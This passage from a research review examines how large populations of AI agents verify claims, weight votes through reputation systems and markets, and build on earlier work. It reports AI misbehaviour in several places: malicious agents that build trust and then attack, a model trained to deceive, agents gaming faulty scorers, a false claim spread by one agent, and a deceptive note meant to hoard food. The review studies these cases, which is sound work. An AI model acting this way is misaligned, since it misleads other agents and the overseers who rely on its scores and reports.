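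The judge found 80.7% of the failures that the experts had identified, and 85.4% of the failures it reported were among theirs. The corresponding figures for a single call to Claude Opus 5, which saw only the transcript, were 63.5% and 70.2%. Combined with the reported accuracy, the judge's figures imply that it raised a false alarm in about 4% of the cases where a pattern was absent. Treating each pattern as a result gives an r of about 0.20 for the judge and 0.40 for the single call.

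These figures are close to the threshold, but they should not be read as r for a real archive. One research result can contain several failures, so a judge might miss one and still reject the result because of another. Some failures, such as a poorly organised report, don't make the conclusion false. The researchers had also refined their list of patterns on the same 50 runs, so the agreement may be higher than it would be on new ones.

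A usable estimate would need a set of real results by agents, some correct and some wrong, each checked by an external verifier, and a record of which ones the reviewer accepted. It would also need separate figures for new and inherited errors. The patterns Fei and colleagues describe include errors that spread from one stage of a project to the next, but none of these studies measured how often a reviewer accepts sound reasoning that rests on another agent's false result.

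## Can reputation systems give reliable agents more influence?

A population that produces thousands of claims a day can't check each one thoroughly. A reputation system uses agents' past conduct to decide whose unchecked claims deserve more trust. The groups Das and Roy studied became more accurate when influence matched ability, but a working population usually doesn't have the correct answers needed to measure ability.

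### The parts of a reputation system

An identity links an agent's actions over time, and a record stores those actions and their outcomes. A scoring rule turns the record into a number that determines the agent's influence, such as the weight of its vote or its right to review other agents' work.

A common scoring rule is Beta Reputation, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced in 2002. It starts each agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, adds the agent's real results, and uses the share of successes as the score. A new agent scores 50%. An agent with 8 successes in 10 attempts scores 9/12, or 75%, and one with 80 in 100 scores 81/102, or 79%. The imaginary results stop a short lucky streak from earning a perfect score.

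### How much should a better agent's vote count?

Suppose that two answers are equally likely beforehand, and that the voters err independently. A vote from an agent with accuracy p multiplies the odds of its answer by p/(1 − p). The odds from independent voters multiply together, so their logarithms add up, and the best weight for each vote is

log(p / (1 − p))

An agent that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, using natural logarithms, and one that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. If three weaker agents disagree with the strong one, their combined weight is 2.54, so the group should follow the strong agent, whose answer has a 60% chance of being right. If a fourth weak agent joined them, the group should follow the weak agents instead. With one strong agent and three weak ones, the weighted vote is right 95% of the time, compared with 86% for an equal vote that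 breaks ties by tossing a coin.

Weighting each vote by accuracy itself would give the wrong result here, because the three weak votes would add up to 2.1 against 0.95. The formula also gives zero weight to an agent that is right half the time, and negative weight to one that is right less often, since that agent's vote is evidence for the other answer.

These weights are correct only if the agents make errors independently. If the three weak agents are copies that always give the same answer, their three votes provide no more evidence than one, so their combined weight should be 0.85.

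### When agreement earns reputation

The formula requires each agent's accuracy. The easiest way to estimate this is to count how often the agent agrees with the majority, but that method can rank the most accurate agent last.

Suppose five agents answer 100 questions, of which 80 are easy and 20 are misleading. Four ordinary agents get all the easy questions right and all choose the same wrong answer on the misleading ones. The fifth agent, an expert, gets everything right. The ordinary agents agree with the majority every time, so Beta Reputation gives each of them a score of 99%. The expert agrees only 80 times and scores 79%. Under the log-odds formula, each ordinary agent's vote then counts more than three times as much as the expert's.

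The expert loses reputation on the questions where the group needs the expert. As the expert's weight falls, the weighted vote becomes more lopsided, which makes the majority's mistakes look more certain.

### Known answers, later outcomes and peers' opinions

Scoring agents on questions with known answers avoids this problem. The expert would score higher than the others if the test included some misleading questions. But the test must resemble the real work, and good results in one subject may be weak evidence of skill in another. Agents may also have seen public test questions in training.

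Later outcomes can test real work, for example by showing whether a forecast came true or a program failed in use. But these outcomes may take months to appear, and credit is hard to assign when many agents may have contributed. Some claims never produce an observable outcome.

Peers' opinions are always available and can be informative. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents rated one another's answers. The correlation between an agent's average rating and its true accuracy was 0.90 on TruthfulQA and 0.87 on school mathematics. Self-ratings on TruthfulQA had a correlation of only 0.54 with accuracy. But a good overall ranking doesn't show that peers recognise a correct minority on a misleading question. The paper also warns that agents in a group could agree with one another while failing to track correctness, and that familiarity with the benchmarks may have raised the correlations.

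### Do peer-prediction methods survive shared errors?

Peer prediction is a more careful way to use peers' reports when nobody knows the truth. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) explains that the method compares agents' reports with one another to reward truthful ones. It rewards a report for the information it gives about what others will say, because rewarding simple agreement would reward everyone for always saying "yes". If reports are unrelated, the expected reward should be zero.

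Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one agent's answer before and after seeing another's. The second agent's score is

log(probability after) − log(probability before)

An agent earns log 2, or 0.69, if its answer raises the estimate from 25% to 50%, and loses the same amount if its answer lowers the estimate from 50% to 25%.

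The expert can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then restored most of its lost truthfulness by training it on scores from an expert with only 135 million. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over a hundredfold.

Peer prediction can have stable outcomes other than honesty. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that in the original method, agents may do at least as well by all giving uninformative reports as by reporting honestly. Qiu and colleagues prove that in a later design, which they use, honesty gives every agent the highest expected score of any stable outcome. Their proof assumes that all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second proof drops this assumption but needs a large and varied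 pool of participants.

However, honesty in these proofs means that an agent reports the answer it believes, even if that answer is wrong. Shared errors can therefore earn high scores. Suppose the wording of a set of yes-or-no questions suggests "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, regardless of the truth. Agents that follow the wording always agree, so each one's answer perfectly predicts the others' and scores 0.69 per question, even though they are right only half the time. An agent that works out the true answers scores zero on average, because the true answers don't help predict what the others will say.

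The random-string control described earlier shows that models can agree in this way even when there is no right answer. Qiu and colleagues suggest that better-informed agents might still earn credit, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. An answer that explained the tempting mistake might help the expert predict it. But the surprisingly popular rule also relies on the ability to guess others' mistakes, and in tests by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues it failed to recover the correct answer when only a minority gave it. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to preventing lies and lazy answers than to exposing honest mistakes that agents share.

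### MiniRep: checking the current answer as well as the record

A dishonest agent can also exploit a reputation system by building a good record until its vote carries weight and then submitting wrong answers. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by judging each new answer before deciding how much the agent's record should count.

MiniRep works on the final vote of a debate, in four steps:

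1. It scores each answer's quality, using agreement among the agents and the verdict of a small language model. Another small model looks for signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions.
2. It adjusts each agent's historical weight. A quality score 0.2 above the group's median multiplies the weight by about 1.8, while a suspicious answer loses almost all its weight.
3. It limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, then selects some of the agents for the final vote.
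4. After the vote, it updates the records. An agent's recent quality score falls faster after a bad answer than it rises after a good one, and a suspicious answer brings a penalty lasting at least three tasks.

The researchers tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks in each of mathematics, programming and emotion labelling. They varied the mix of models, the choice of malicious agents and the type of attack, which gave 112 attack conditions for each kind of task. The table compares MiniRep with equal votes and two older reputation systems. One of these, EigenTrust, was designed to give more weight to ratings from trusted raters.

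| Method | Mathematics, no attack | Mathematics, attack | Programming, no attack | Programming, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59.3% | 43.8% | 79.5% | 51.8% |
| Beta Reputation | 55.3% | 54.4% | 76.8% | 73.9% |
| EigenTrust | 56.0% | 42.0% | 76.5% | 77.9% |
| MiniRep | 66.8% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 78.2% |

Reputation clearly helped in programming, where attacks cut the accuracy of equal voting by almost 28 points. But EigenTrust did nearly as well there as MiniRep. Without an attack, both older systems did worse than equal voting. Results on the emotion task were mixed.

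MiniRep also coped with malicious agents that built up a good record before attacking. In one set of programming tests, these agents behaved honestly for 30 tasks and then attacked on every later one. MiniRep's accuracy was 81% to 82%, compared with 45% to 48% for equal votes and 78% to 81% for the best older system in each test.

MiniRep's lead in mathematics may come more from the small language model than from reputation. All the reputation systems used that model's verdicts to update their records, but only MiniRep also used them before choosing the current answer. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the two effects separately. They also replayed stored answers without rounds of discussion, so the results don't show how MiniRep handles agents that have already persuaded one another.

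MiniRep doesn't fully avoid the problem of rewarding agreement either. The small model's verdict normally makes up 75% of an answer's quality score, and agreement makes up the other 25%, before a small adjustment for format. If agreement is strong and the model's verdict is less favourable, MiniRep reduces the verdict's share to 64%. This protects good answers when the small model misjudges them, but it also gives more protection to wrong answers that agents agree on.

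### Deliberative Curation: reputation in a shared archive

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for a knowledge base that many agents write and maintain. Under these rules, an agent's reputation determines both what it may do and how much its votes count.

Newcomers can contribute to a low-risk area, but they can't review or dispute anything. An agent with enough activity and a high enough score may review other agents' work. An agent that meets a higher threshold may also dispute material the archive has already accepted. A separate program enforces these rules and has no vote.

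Most new items enter the archive if no reviewer objects within a few hours. An objection leads to a discussion and then a vote, in which reviewers can't see one another's choices until voting ends. Each reviewer votes +1, 0 or −1, and the program multiplies each vote by the reviewer's weight. In Johnson's simulation, an item passes with a total of 0.6 or more and fails with −0.3 or less, if at least three agents take part. In the full design, an item with a total in between goes to an arbiter, who judges whether the process was fair rather than whether the item is true.

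In a dispute, new reviewers replace the original ones, and removing an item takes a larger majority than accepting it did. Challengers gain reputation if they succeed and lose some if they fail. Limits on the number of disputes stop agents from challenging the same item forever.

Johnson simulated 100 scripted agents, not language models, reviewing 1,000 items. In the moderate scenario, 40% of the agents were honest, and the rest included lazy, malicious, faulty and sycophantic agents. In the harsher one, only 25% were honest. The table gives the share of accepted items that were good:

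| Rules | Moderate scenario | Harsher scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50.9% | 43.0% |
| One agent with a high reputation decides | 69.0% | 62.1% |
| Majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Full protocol without reputation | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Full protocol without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |

Hiding the votes mattered more than reputation in both scenarios, because sycophantic agents could no longer copy the highest-ranked voter. Reputation was more useful when the population was worse, adding 3.2 percentage points in the moderate scenario and 6.9 in the harsher one.

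In the moderate scenario, these figures imply that the protocol accepted substandard items at about 0.22 times the rate of good ones, compared with 0.27 for majority voting. The threshold in the previous section's archive model was also about 0.22, which suggests that a modest gain from reputation could matter in an archive where errors build on one another. The comparison is loose, because many of Johnson's substandard items were mediocre rather than false.

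Agents in the simulation gained reputation mainly by voting with the weighted majority. This worked because the honest agents voted according to each item's true quality, so they shared no misconceptions. Johnson acknowledges that the argument for the scoring rule is circular, since it assumes that honest agents already hold most of the weight. In a population with shared errors, an expert could lose so much reputation that it lost the right to file a dispute.

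The simulation left much of the design untested. It didn't include automatic acceptance or arbitration, and agents never broke enough rules to trigger sanctions and never reached the limits on disputes. It represented discussion only as a small boost to accuracy, and that boost had no significant effect on the results.

Johnson also replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, the system in which users of X rate proposed corrections to posts. The protocol matched the official decision more often than majority voting did when a note had 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% against 98.0%), but less often when it had more than 200 (95.0% against 98.2%). This suggests reputation helps most when there are few votes. The official decisions come from users' ratings, so the test doesn't show which method was closer to the truth.

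### Paying agents for useful work

A market can score agents by what they achieve instead of by what others think of them. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues at Harvard (2026) built a market in which agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. All the agents run on the same model, but each has its own instructions for when to act and what to do.

Agents bid for each step they consider themselves suited to, and the highest bidder takes it. That agent pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward that its step earns. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a verifier bids 7, and the finished task earns 10. The planner, which acts first, pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the executor, for a profit of 3. The executor pays 5 and receives 7, for a profit of 2, and the verifier pays 7 and receives 10, for a profit of 3. The planner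 therefore profits from useful early work even though only the last step earns a reward.

If the task fails, the verifier loses 7 and the other two keep their profits. But a verifier that keeps buying bad work will go bankrupt, and the agents that supplied it will lose their customer. The system replaces bankrupt agents with revised versions. It also creates variations of the richest agents. Each agent keeps the bid it enters with. A newcomer bids slightly more than its rivals, which guarantees it at least one chance to act.

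On a set of mathematics problems, groups built on Llama-3.1-8B started at 15.9% accuracy and reached 57.0% after practice in the best run. Their average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent that could attempt each problem in full. On financial research, the groups averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent. That average fell to 48.0% without auctions and to 26.0% when the system stopped replacing failed agents with revised ones, so replacing agents seems to have mattered more than the auctions.

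*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that the groups had only 10 to 17 agents. The researchers still plan to compare them with a single model given the same computing budget. Another market design, from *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), was more accurate overall than a model instructed to assign the work, at a similar cost.

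Paying agents for results would solve the expert's problem in the earlier example, because the expert would earn money on the misleading questions while the majority lost it. But something outside the market has to determine whether the task succeeded. Income can also reflect skills other than reliability. In the simulated labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), GPT-OSS-120B had an average rating of 3.34 stars out of five and GPT-5 had 2.80, yet their market shares were similar, at 15.0% and 14.2%. Success there depended partly on how agents set prices and invested in training.

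### Copies, new identities and old records

Human reputation systems rely on each participant being a separate person who can't easily start again under a new name, and neither condition holds for AI agents.

Copies of one model can build separate reputations while sharing every flaw. MiniRep therefore lets three equally weighted copies count for at most 1.11 times as much as one. This limit is right for copies whose errors have a correlation of about 0.85, according to the formula for effective voters. The *SynthAVE* study found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family, so the limit may sometimes be too strict. The limit also requires a trustworthy record of which model each agent uses, and it doesn't address errors shared by models from different companies.

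New identities cost almost nothing. If an unknown agent's vote counts for even 0.05, twenty new accounts have as much influence as one agent with a weight of 1. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. An agent with a bad record can also start over under a new name. Under Beta Reputation, an agent with two successes in ten tries scores 25%, while a new agent scores 50%. Giving newcomers almost no influence removes the incentive to start over, but it also means ignoring good newcomers for longer. Johnson concludes that reputation needs support from other measures, such as a registration fee for the people who operate agents.

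A record also goes out of date when a company updates the model behind an agent. Suppose an agent answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and an update then lowers its accuracy to 60%. After 50 more answers, Beta Reputation still gives it a score of about 80%. Johnson's protocol gives old evidence less weight when an agent is inactive, but this doesn't help if the agent keeps working through the update. Keeping a separate record for each version would help, but the agent would then have little or no record after each update.

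Finally, many agents don't remember earlier sessions. A person who loses reputation may behave better to regain it, but an agent that can't remember a penalty can't learn from it. For such agents, reputation works mainly by selecting the better ones and does little to change how any of them behave. Johnson therefore has the system enforce restrictions directly and notify the agent's operator.

### Authentication and truth

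Reputation depends on authentication, which confirms who sent a message. Without it, an impostor could use another agent's reputation. A digital signature can show that a message came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't been altered since, but not that the message is true. In the AI Village, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself sent the false claim that Heifer International had validated the benefits tool, so its signature on that message would have been valid.

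Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, similarly distinguishes whether an attacker has compromised an agent from whether an uncompromised agent is competent. Reputation reflects only an agent's average competence, so even an agent with an excellent record can be wrong about a particular claim. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue that trust should rest on demonstrated competence and falsifiability as well as good conduct.

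### The case for reputation as an institution

Reputation is still useful despite these limits, because without it agents in a large population have to treat every stranger alike. Ghoroghi describes reputation as the institutional memory that makes large anonymous societies workable. It lets agents benefit from other agents' experience, even if they would otherwise forget it. A system can also use reputation to decide what to check, for instance by sending more work from unproven agents to an external verifier.

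A limited number of external checks can improve many later decisions. In the example with five agents, suppose an external verifier checks a random 20 of the 100 questions. On average, it finds four mistakes by each ordinary agent and none by the expert. Beta Reputation then gives the expert a score of 95% and the others 77%, which reverses the ranking that agreement produced.

This still doesn't change the vote on any misleading question, because the expert's log-odds weight is 3.04 and the four ordinary agents have 1.22 each, or 4.90 together. But the same checks show that these four make the same mistakes. If the system limits their combined weight the way MiniRep limits the weight of copies, that weight falls to 1.41 and the expert wins.

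## What have long-running agent populations produced so far?

Most of the experiments described so far ended after a few rounds, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance. In longer projects, agents have worked for hours, days or weeks on tasks that often had no answer key. These populations can produce a great deal through many separate attempts alone. Their progress compounds only if they also build on their earlier work and improve as measured by a check outside the population.

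### Finding flaws and building games

Anthropic's 45-agent search for software flaws was one of the more productive projects. The agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview and made 266 findings while generating 27 million tokens. Anthropic also had agents on the same model search separately, each in an assigned part of the code. Those agents made 21 findings in 6.5 million tokens, so they used about three times as many tokens per finding.

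Much of this difference came from where the agents searched. The separate agents had to search each project's core code, while the group could search anywhere and made about half of its findings outside the core. Anthropic considers the cost per finding similar within the core code. The forum may have helped the group choose where to search, but separate agents might also have done better with the same freedom.

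The two searches had only 12 findings in common, and Anthropic concludes that they largely complement each other. But the separate agents made only 21 findings, and the group found more than half of them too. Some of the group's 266 findings may be wrong, because Anthropic gives no error rate for the arbiter agent that approved them.

The agents made some use of the group's earlier work by building tools and learning to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. But they didn't rely on one another's findings, so if one agent missed a flaw, the others could carry on as before.

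Agents building a game depend on one another much more, because the parts have to fit together. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game for the web, with a forum and a shared store of code. It told some groups to form their own teams, gave others a list of teams to form, such as programming and play-testing, and put others under an agent acting as chief executive. The games were poor in every case. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn.

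The groups differed in how well they coordinated. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that becomes part of the product once someone merges it. With 80 agents, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their changes and worked on shared files.

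Better coordination still didn't produce a good game. A merged change becomes part of the product, but it doesn't necessarily make the game more enjoyable. The agents had only their own judgement to tell whether it did, and Anthropic concludes that models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction.

### Research faster than people can review it

The shortage of human judgement is even clearer in a project that lasted several weeks. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave agents short descriptions of research areas, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Five of the six areas were theoretical, including optimisation and thermodynamics. In the sixth, catalysis, they asked only for proposed experiments.

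Agents kept starting other agents, all on one machine, and judging from the logs, thousands probably took part. The work ran on four subscriptions that cost $800 a month in total. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks of usage alone would have cost more than $15,000. The agents produced material for 45 papers, including 22 complete drafts, and proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments. The output came to 1,699 pages.

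People would need much longer to review this work than the agents took to produce it. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that one person would need more than seven months, allowing three working days for each paper and programme. They think the estimate is more likely too low than too high.

Agents have done most of the checking so far. An agent with no memory of the work had to review each result, and agents running on one company's models checked work from another's, which should make shared errors less likely. The agents also proved some results in Lean, but the researchers have yet to confirm that the formal statements match the drafts. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they have checked themselves, which is encouraging but doesn't establish an error rate. They expect that some drafts would not survive review.

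One correction shows both the value and the limits of this process. Agents wrote a program that calculates lower bounds for optimisation problems and issues certificates for a second program to check. They reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Agents later audited the second program and found that it accepted some invalid steps. After they repaired it, only 188 of the old certificates passed, and a new run certified bounds for 203 problems. None of the bounds turned out to be false, but about 30% of the original certificates didn't prove their bounds.

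Agents found every error the researchers know about. Such corrections can help keep a shared archive reliable, but they don't show how many errors the original agents and the reviewers both missed.

The agents reused earlier work by writing papers from their own notes and correcting old results. No one has yet measured whether their later results were better than their earlier ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira say it is speculative whether many small advances will compound into something larger.

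They also describe a much larger effort with a stronger check. In September 2026, OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. The agents produced a proof that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The run shows that a large population can work on a famous problem and have its answer checked by an external verifier. How much the agents gained from one another's work is unclear, because the result could also have come from the many separate attempts that ten thousand agents make.

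### Improving on earlier solutions

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) offers clearer evidence of agents improving on earlier work. The system keeps an archive of scored solutions to each problem. A new agent receives one of these solutions, a summary of the archive and some notes, then works for up to an hour. A program that the agent can't change scores the result and adds it to the archive.

To choose which solution a new agent starts from, the system gives each one a weight:

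weight = σ(10 × (s − a)) / (1 + c)

Here s is the solution's score, a is the average score of the best three solutions, and c is the number of new solutions that agents have developed from it. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A solution that matches the average of the best three but has led to four others gets a weight of 0.5/5, or 0.10. One that scores 0.2 lower but has led to none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose it. This weighting keeps agents from all working on the highest-scoring solution.

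Ganesan applied the system to 14 problems over six days in October 2026, for about $180. It beat four published records in quantum information. For example, one agent found a circuit with 44 gates in 6 layers for preparing a quantum error-correcting code. The best published circuits used 44 gates in 8 layers or 45 gates in 7. Programs that the agents hadn't written confirmed all four results.

A related project, to redesign part of a computer chip, shows how the agents built on earlier designs. The energy figures are in femtojoules for each basic arithmetic operation:

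| Main change | Starting point | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original design) | – | 578.9 |
| Sent inputs along whole rows at once | Original design | 346.9 |
| Switched off the clock in idle parts | 346.9 design | 274.9 |
| Added arithmetic circuits from another agent's design | 274.9 design | 252.8 |
| Handled four rows in each stage | 274.9 design | 188.2 |
| Changed how the chip stores its inputs | 188.2 design | 128.8 |

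Each design had to give exactly the right results and meet limits on timing and size. The last design used only slightly more energy on a hidden workload (130.1) than on the one the agents could see, so they hadn't just tuned it to the visible test. The figures come from simulation, and the baseline was an existing open design that nobody had optimised by hand. Still, the later designs built on earlier ones and did better on an external check, so this small population's work compounded on this task.

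However, about seven in ten attempts in the original 14 projects made no genuine improvement. Of the 104 attempts, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from, but eight of those owed some or all of their gain to faults in the scoring. In the six problems examined more closely, every new best came in the first or second round of a session.

The agents also relied on a person for much of their memory. Between sessions, Ganesan updated the notes with what the agents had already measured, and these notes were the main way the agents learned from the previous session. For the chip, he chose the best design from the first session as the starting point for the second.

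The system could in principle have learned better working habits on its own. From the records of 16 attempts, it produced four pieces of advice for later agents, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. With this advice, scores rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of test tasks and stayed at 1.000 on another, but costs doubled. The system rejected the advice because its rules allowed costs to rise by at most 50%. The agents did build up better solutions, but there is no evidence yet that they improved at doing research.

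### When the scoring is wrong

An archive that favours high scores will also favour solutions that exploit a fault in the scoring. Ganesan reports four such incidents, most of which occurred within a single round of work.

One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. An agent had designed one with five parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In the next session, an agent reduced the count to one in two and a half minutes by moving the other four into the program as fixed constants. The scorer no longer counted those four numbers, but the network still needed them, and a stricter count put the total back at five.

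In another project, agents searched the brightness records of about 17,000 stars for the small dips caused by a planet passing in front. They submitted glitches that showed dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a planet can't block more than 100% of a star's light. After Ganesan tightened the rules, an agent noticed that single and double dips still earned extra credit without limit, and submitted 279 of them. The search eventually produced one planet candidate, which remains unconfirmed.

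In two of the four incidents, the agents had described the loophole in their own reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading the reports was therefore an easy way to catch the problem. Hidden test data and deliberate attempts to fool the scorer worked better than instructions to the agents.

Ganesan also ran the system three times without human help, and the agents chose the problem and wrote the scoring program. All three runs only matched the existing record. In one, the task was to sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, but an agent had entered the scoring range backwards. The record of 180 comparisons scored 0.455, a worse solution with 186 scored 1.0, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.

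None of the system's checks caught this. One check confirmed that the program counted comparisons correctly but didn't test whether fewer comparisons earned a higher score. An agent auditing the task assumed that the range ran in the right direction. The agent writing the final report noticed that two scores disagreed but didn't work out why. If an agent had broken the record, the system would have left its solution in the archive without reporting it.

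### Whether a discovery is new

A result can be correct without being new. In the first of Ganesan's unassisted runs, an agent assumed the record for a problem about error-correcting codes was 215. A second agent searched more widely and found a public solution with 223. Without that search, the system could have rediscovered a known solution and announced it as a breakthrough.

Nobody can search unpublished work in the same way, which became an issue after Anthropic used about 950 agents to search DNA databases. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), the agents examined more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that they found a previously unknown enzyme system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.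 The system's function was still unknown, but it resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence mechanism that became the basis of a gene-editing tool.

Human scientists then tested the system in experiments, which checked the finding outside the agent population. The experiments could show what the enzymes do, but not whether someone else had found them first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was "essentially the same" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Rodríguez Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

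Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since two groups can make the same discovery independently.

The case is also weak evidence on whether agents benefit from sharing work. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a single agent spotted the repeated DNA by eye. The large population may have helped mainly by searching many places at once.

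### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social media platform where AI agents write posts and comment on one another's. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether its population, then more than two million agents, could do more than a single model. The researchers posted tasks with known answers from accounts they had created to look like ordinary agents.

The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Another model compared the comments with the correct answers, both one by one and as a whole discussion. The researchers also gave the questions to two models that many Moltbook agents used:

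| | All 2,158 questions | 35 questions that received comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| At least one correct comment | 0.19% | 11.4% |
| Correct discussion as a whole | 0.14% | 8.6% |

The first column mostly reflects a lack of discussion, because 98.4% of the questions received no comments. The second column is a fairer comparison, but it covers only 35 questions. The discussions were right on three of them, GPT-5.2 on five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on seven. When the researchers ran GPT-5.2 again on the same questions for another test, it got only three right. The results therefore show no gain from discussion, but the sample is too small to show that discussion made the agents worse.

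For the other test, the researchers removed the answers from the comments and gave the remaining text to nine models as hints. Three models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, so few could have helped. Many agents responded to a difficult question by praising it or calling it interesting.

Li and colleagues also posted 103 simple arithmetic problems and spread the facts needed to solve them across several comments. Unlike in a hidden profile, all the facts were in plain view. No other agent commented on 93 of the problems. On the other ten, agents posted 12 attempted solutions, 11 of them correct. Agents rarely tried to combine the facts, though they usually succeeded when they did.

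The agents mostly failed even to count together. Researchers published 50 posts that each gave a number and invited agents to continue the sequence. Thirty-five posts got no reply, and only six of the 17 replies to the other 15 gave the right next number.

Other posts on the platform also drew little discussion. Popular posts attracted more replies, but agents seldom answered those replies, and most threads went only about one level deep. Agents that rarely read one another can't build on earlier work or form a false consensus through discussion. Stagnation is therefore the better description, although the researchers didn't track whether the quality of posts changed over time. Moltbook's agents also had no particular reason to solve problems for strangers, so the test is weak evidence of what two million agents could do if someone organised them.

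Deployed agents sometimes reach a false consensus, as when agents in the AI Village came to believe that a charity had adopted their tool. Simon's case study *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes another population of deployed agents that came to share, and act on, a false belief about how their work would be graded.

### Simulated societies

Researchers have also built small artificial worlds in which they can record everything agents do. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five worlds of ten agents each for 15 days. Four worlds each used a single model, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents could talk, publish articles, trade credits and vote on rules. They could also write new software tools and share them with everyone if the others approved.

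Shared tools would have been a direct way for the agents to build on each other's work, because each tool adds to what every agent can do. Across all five worlds, the agents created only two. They used one six times and the other three times, and neither reached more than two agents.

They were much more productive at making rules. In the world of Claude agents, the agents cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour, on 58 proposals and added 32 articles to their constitution. Most of these questions had no correct answer, so the near-unanimity isn't a false consensus. But this example does show that a population can produce a lot of text and agreement while adding almost nothing to its abilities.

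In the mixed world, two Claude agents came closer to cumulative research. One published an analysis of 2,110 recorded actions, predicted what would happen next, and cited four earlier articles from the same world, including one by the other Claude agent. Akkil and colleagues present this as an example of agents organising their own research, but they don't rely on the article's numerical findings. A citation shows that an agent used earlier work, but not that either article is right.

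The study also shows that a model can misjudge what happens in such a world. A classifier flagged 81 cases as deception across the five worlds. The researchers compared these with the records of credits, votes and actions, and could confirm 39. Another 11 were part of experiments the agents had openly declared, 14 were false alarms, and 17 were impossible to check. Some of the false alarms were accurate reports of real thefts and arson. The researchers published one representative run for each world and used cheaper models, so the differences between the worlds may not hold more generally.

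*TerraLingua* (2026) focuses on whether written records help knowledge build up across generations. In this simulation, 20 agents start on a grid where food is scarce. They can move, trade energy, have offspring and leave written notes. Each agent lives for at most 100 steps, but its notes can last much longer, so later agents can read and revise them. The researchers compared this with a version in which agents could write notes but never read them, and ran each version five times for up to 3,000 steps:

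| Average result | Agents could read notes | Agents could not read notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Notes rated highly novel | 0.21% | 0.12% |
| Complexity of the notes | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Steps before the population died out or the run ended | 1,671 | 2,251 |

When agents could read notes, they built long chains of them, and the longest chain in each run averaged 175 links. In one case, early records of meetings led to a plan for sharing energy, which later agents developed into a detailed protocol. The researchers interpret such chains as cumulative culture. But it is unsurprising that chains were shorter in the version where agents couldn't read notes, since those agents could hardly build on earlier ones.

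A long chain also doesn't mean the notes got better. Claude models traced the chains and rated each note's novelty, and most notes scored zero. Some notes were deliberately false. One agent warned others that food was scarce in the south so that it could keep the food there for itself.

Survival is the only measure in the table that shows how well the agents coped with their world. Populations survived longer when agents couldn't read notes, perhaps because they had less text to deal with. With only five runs of each version, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the accumulated notes helped populations survive.

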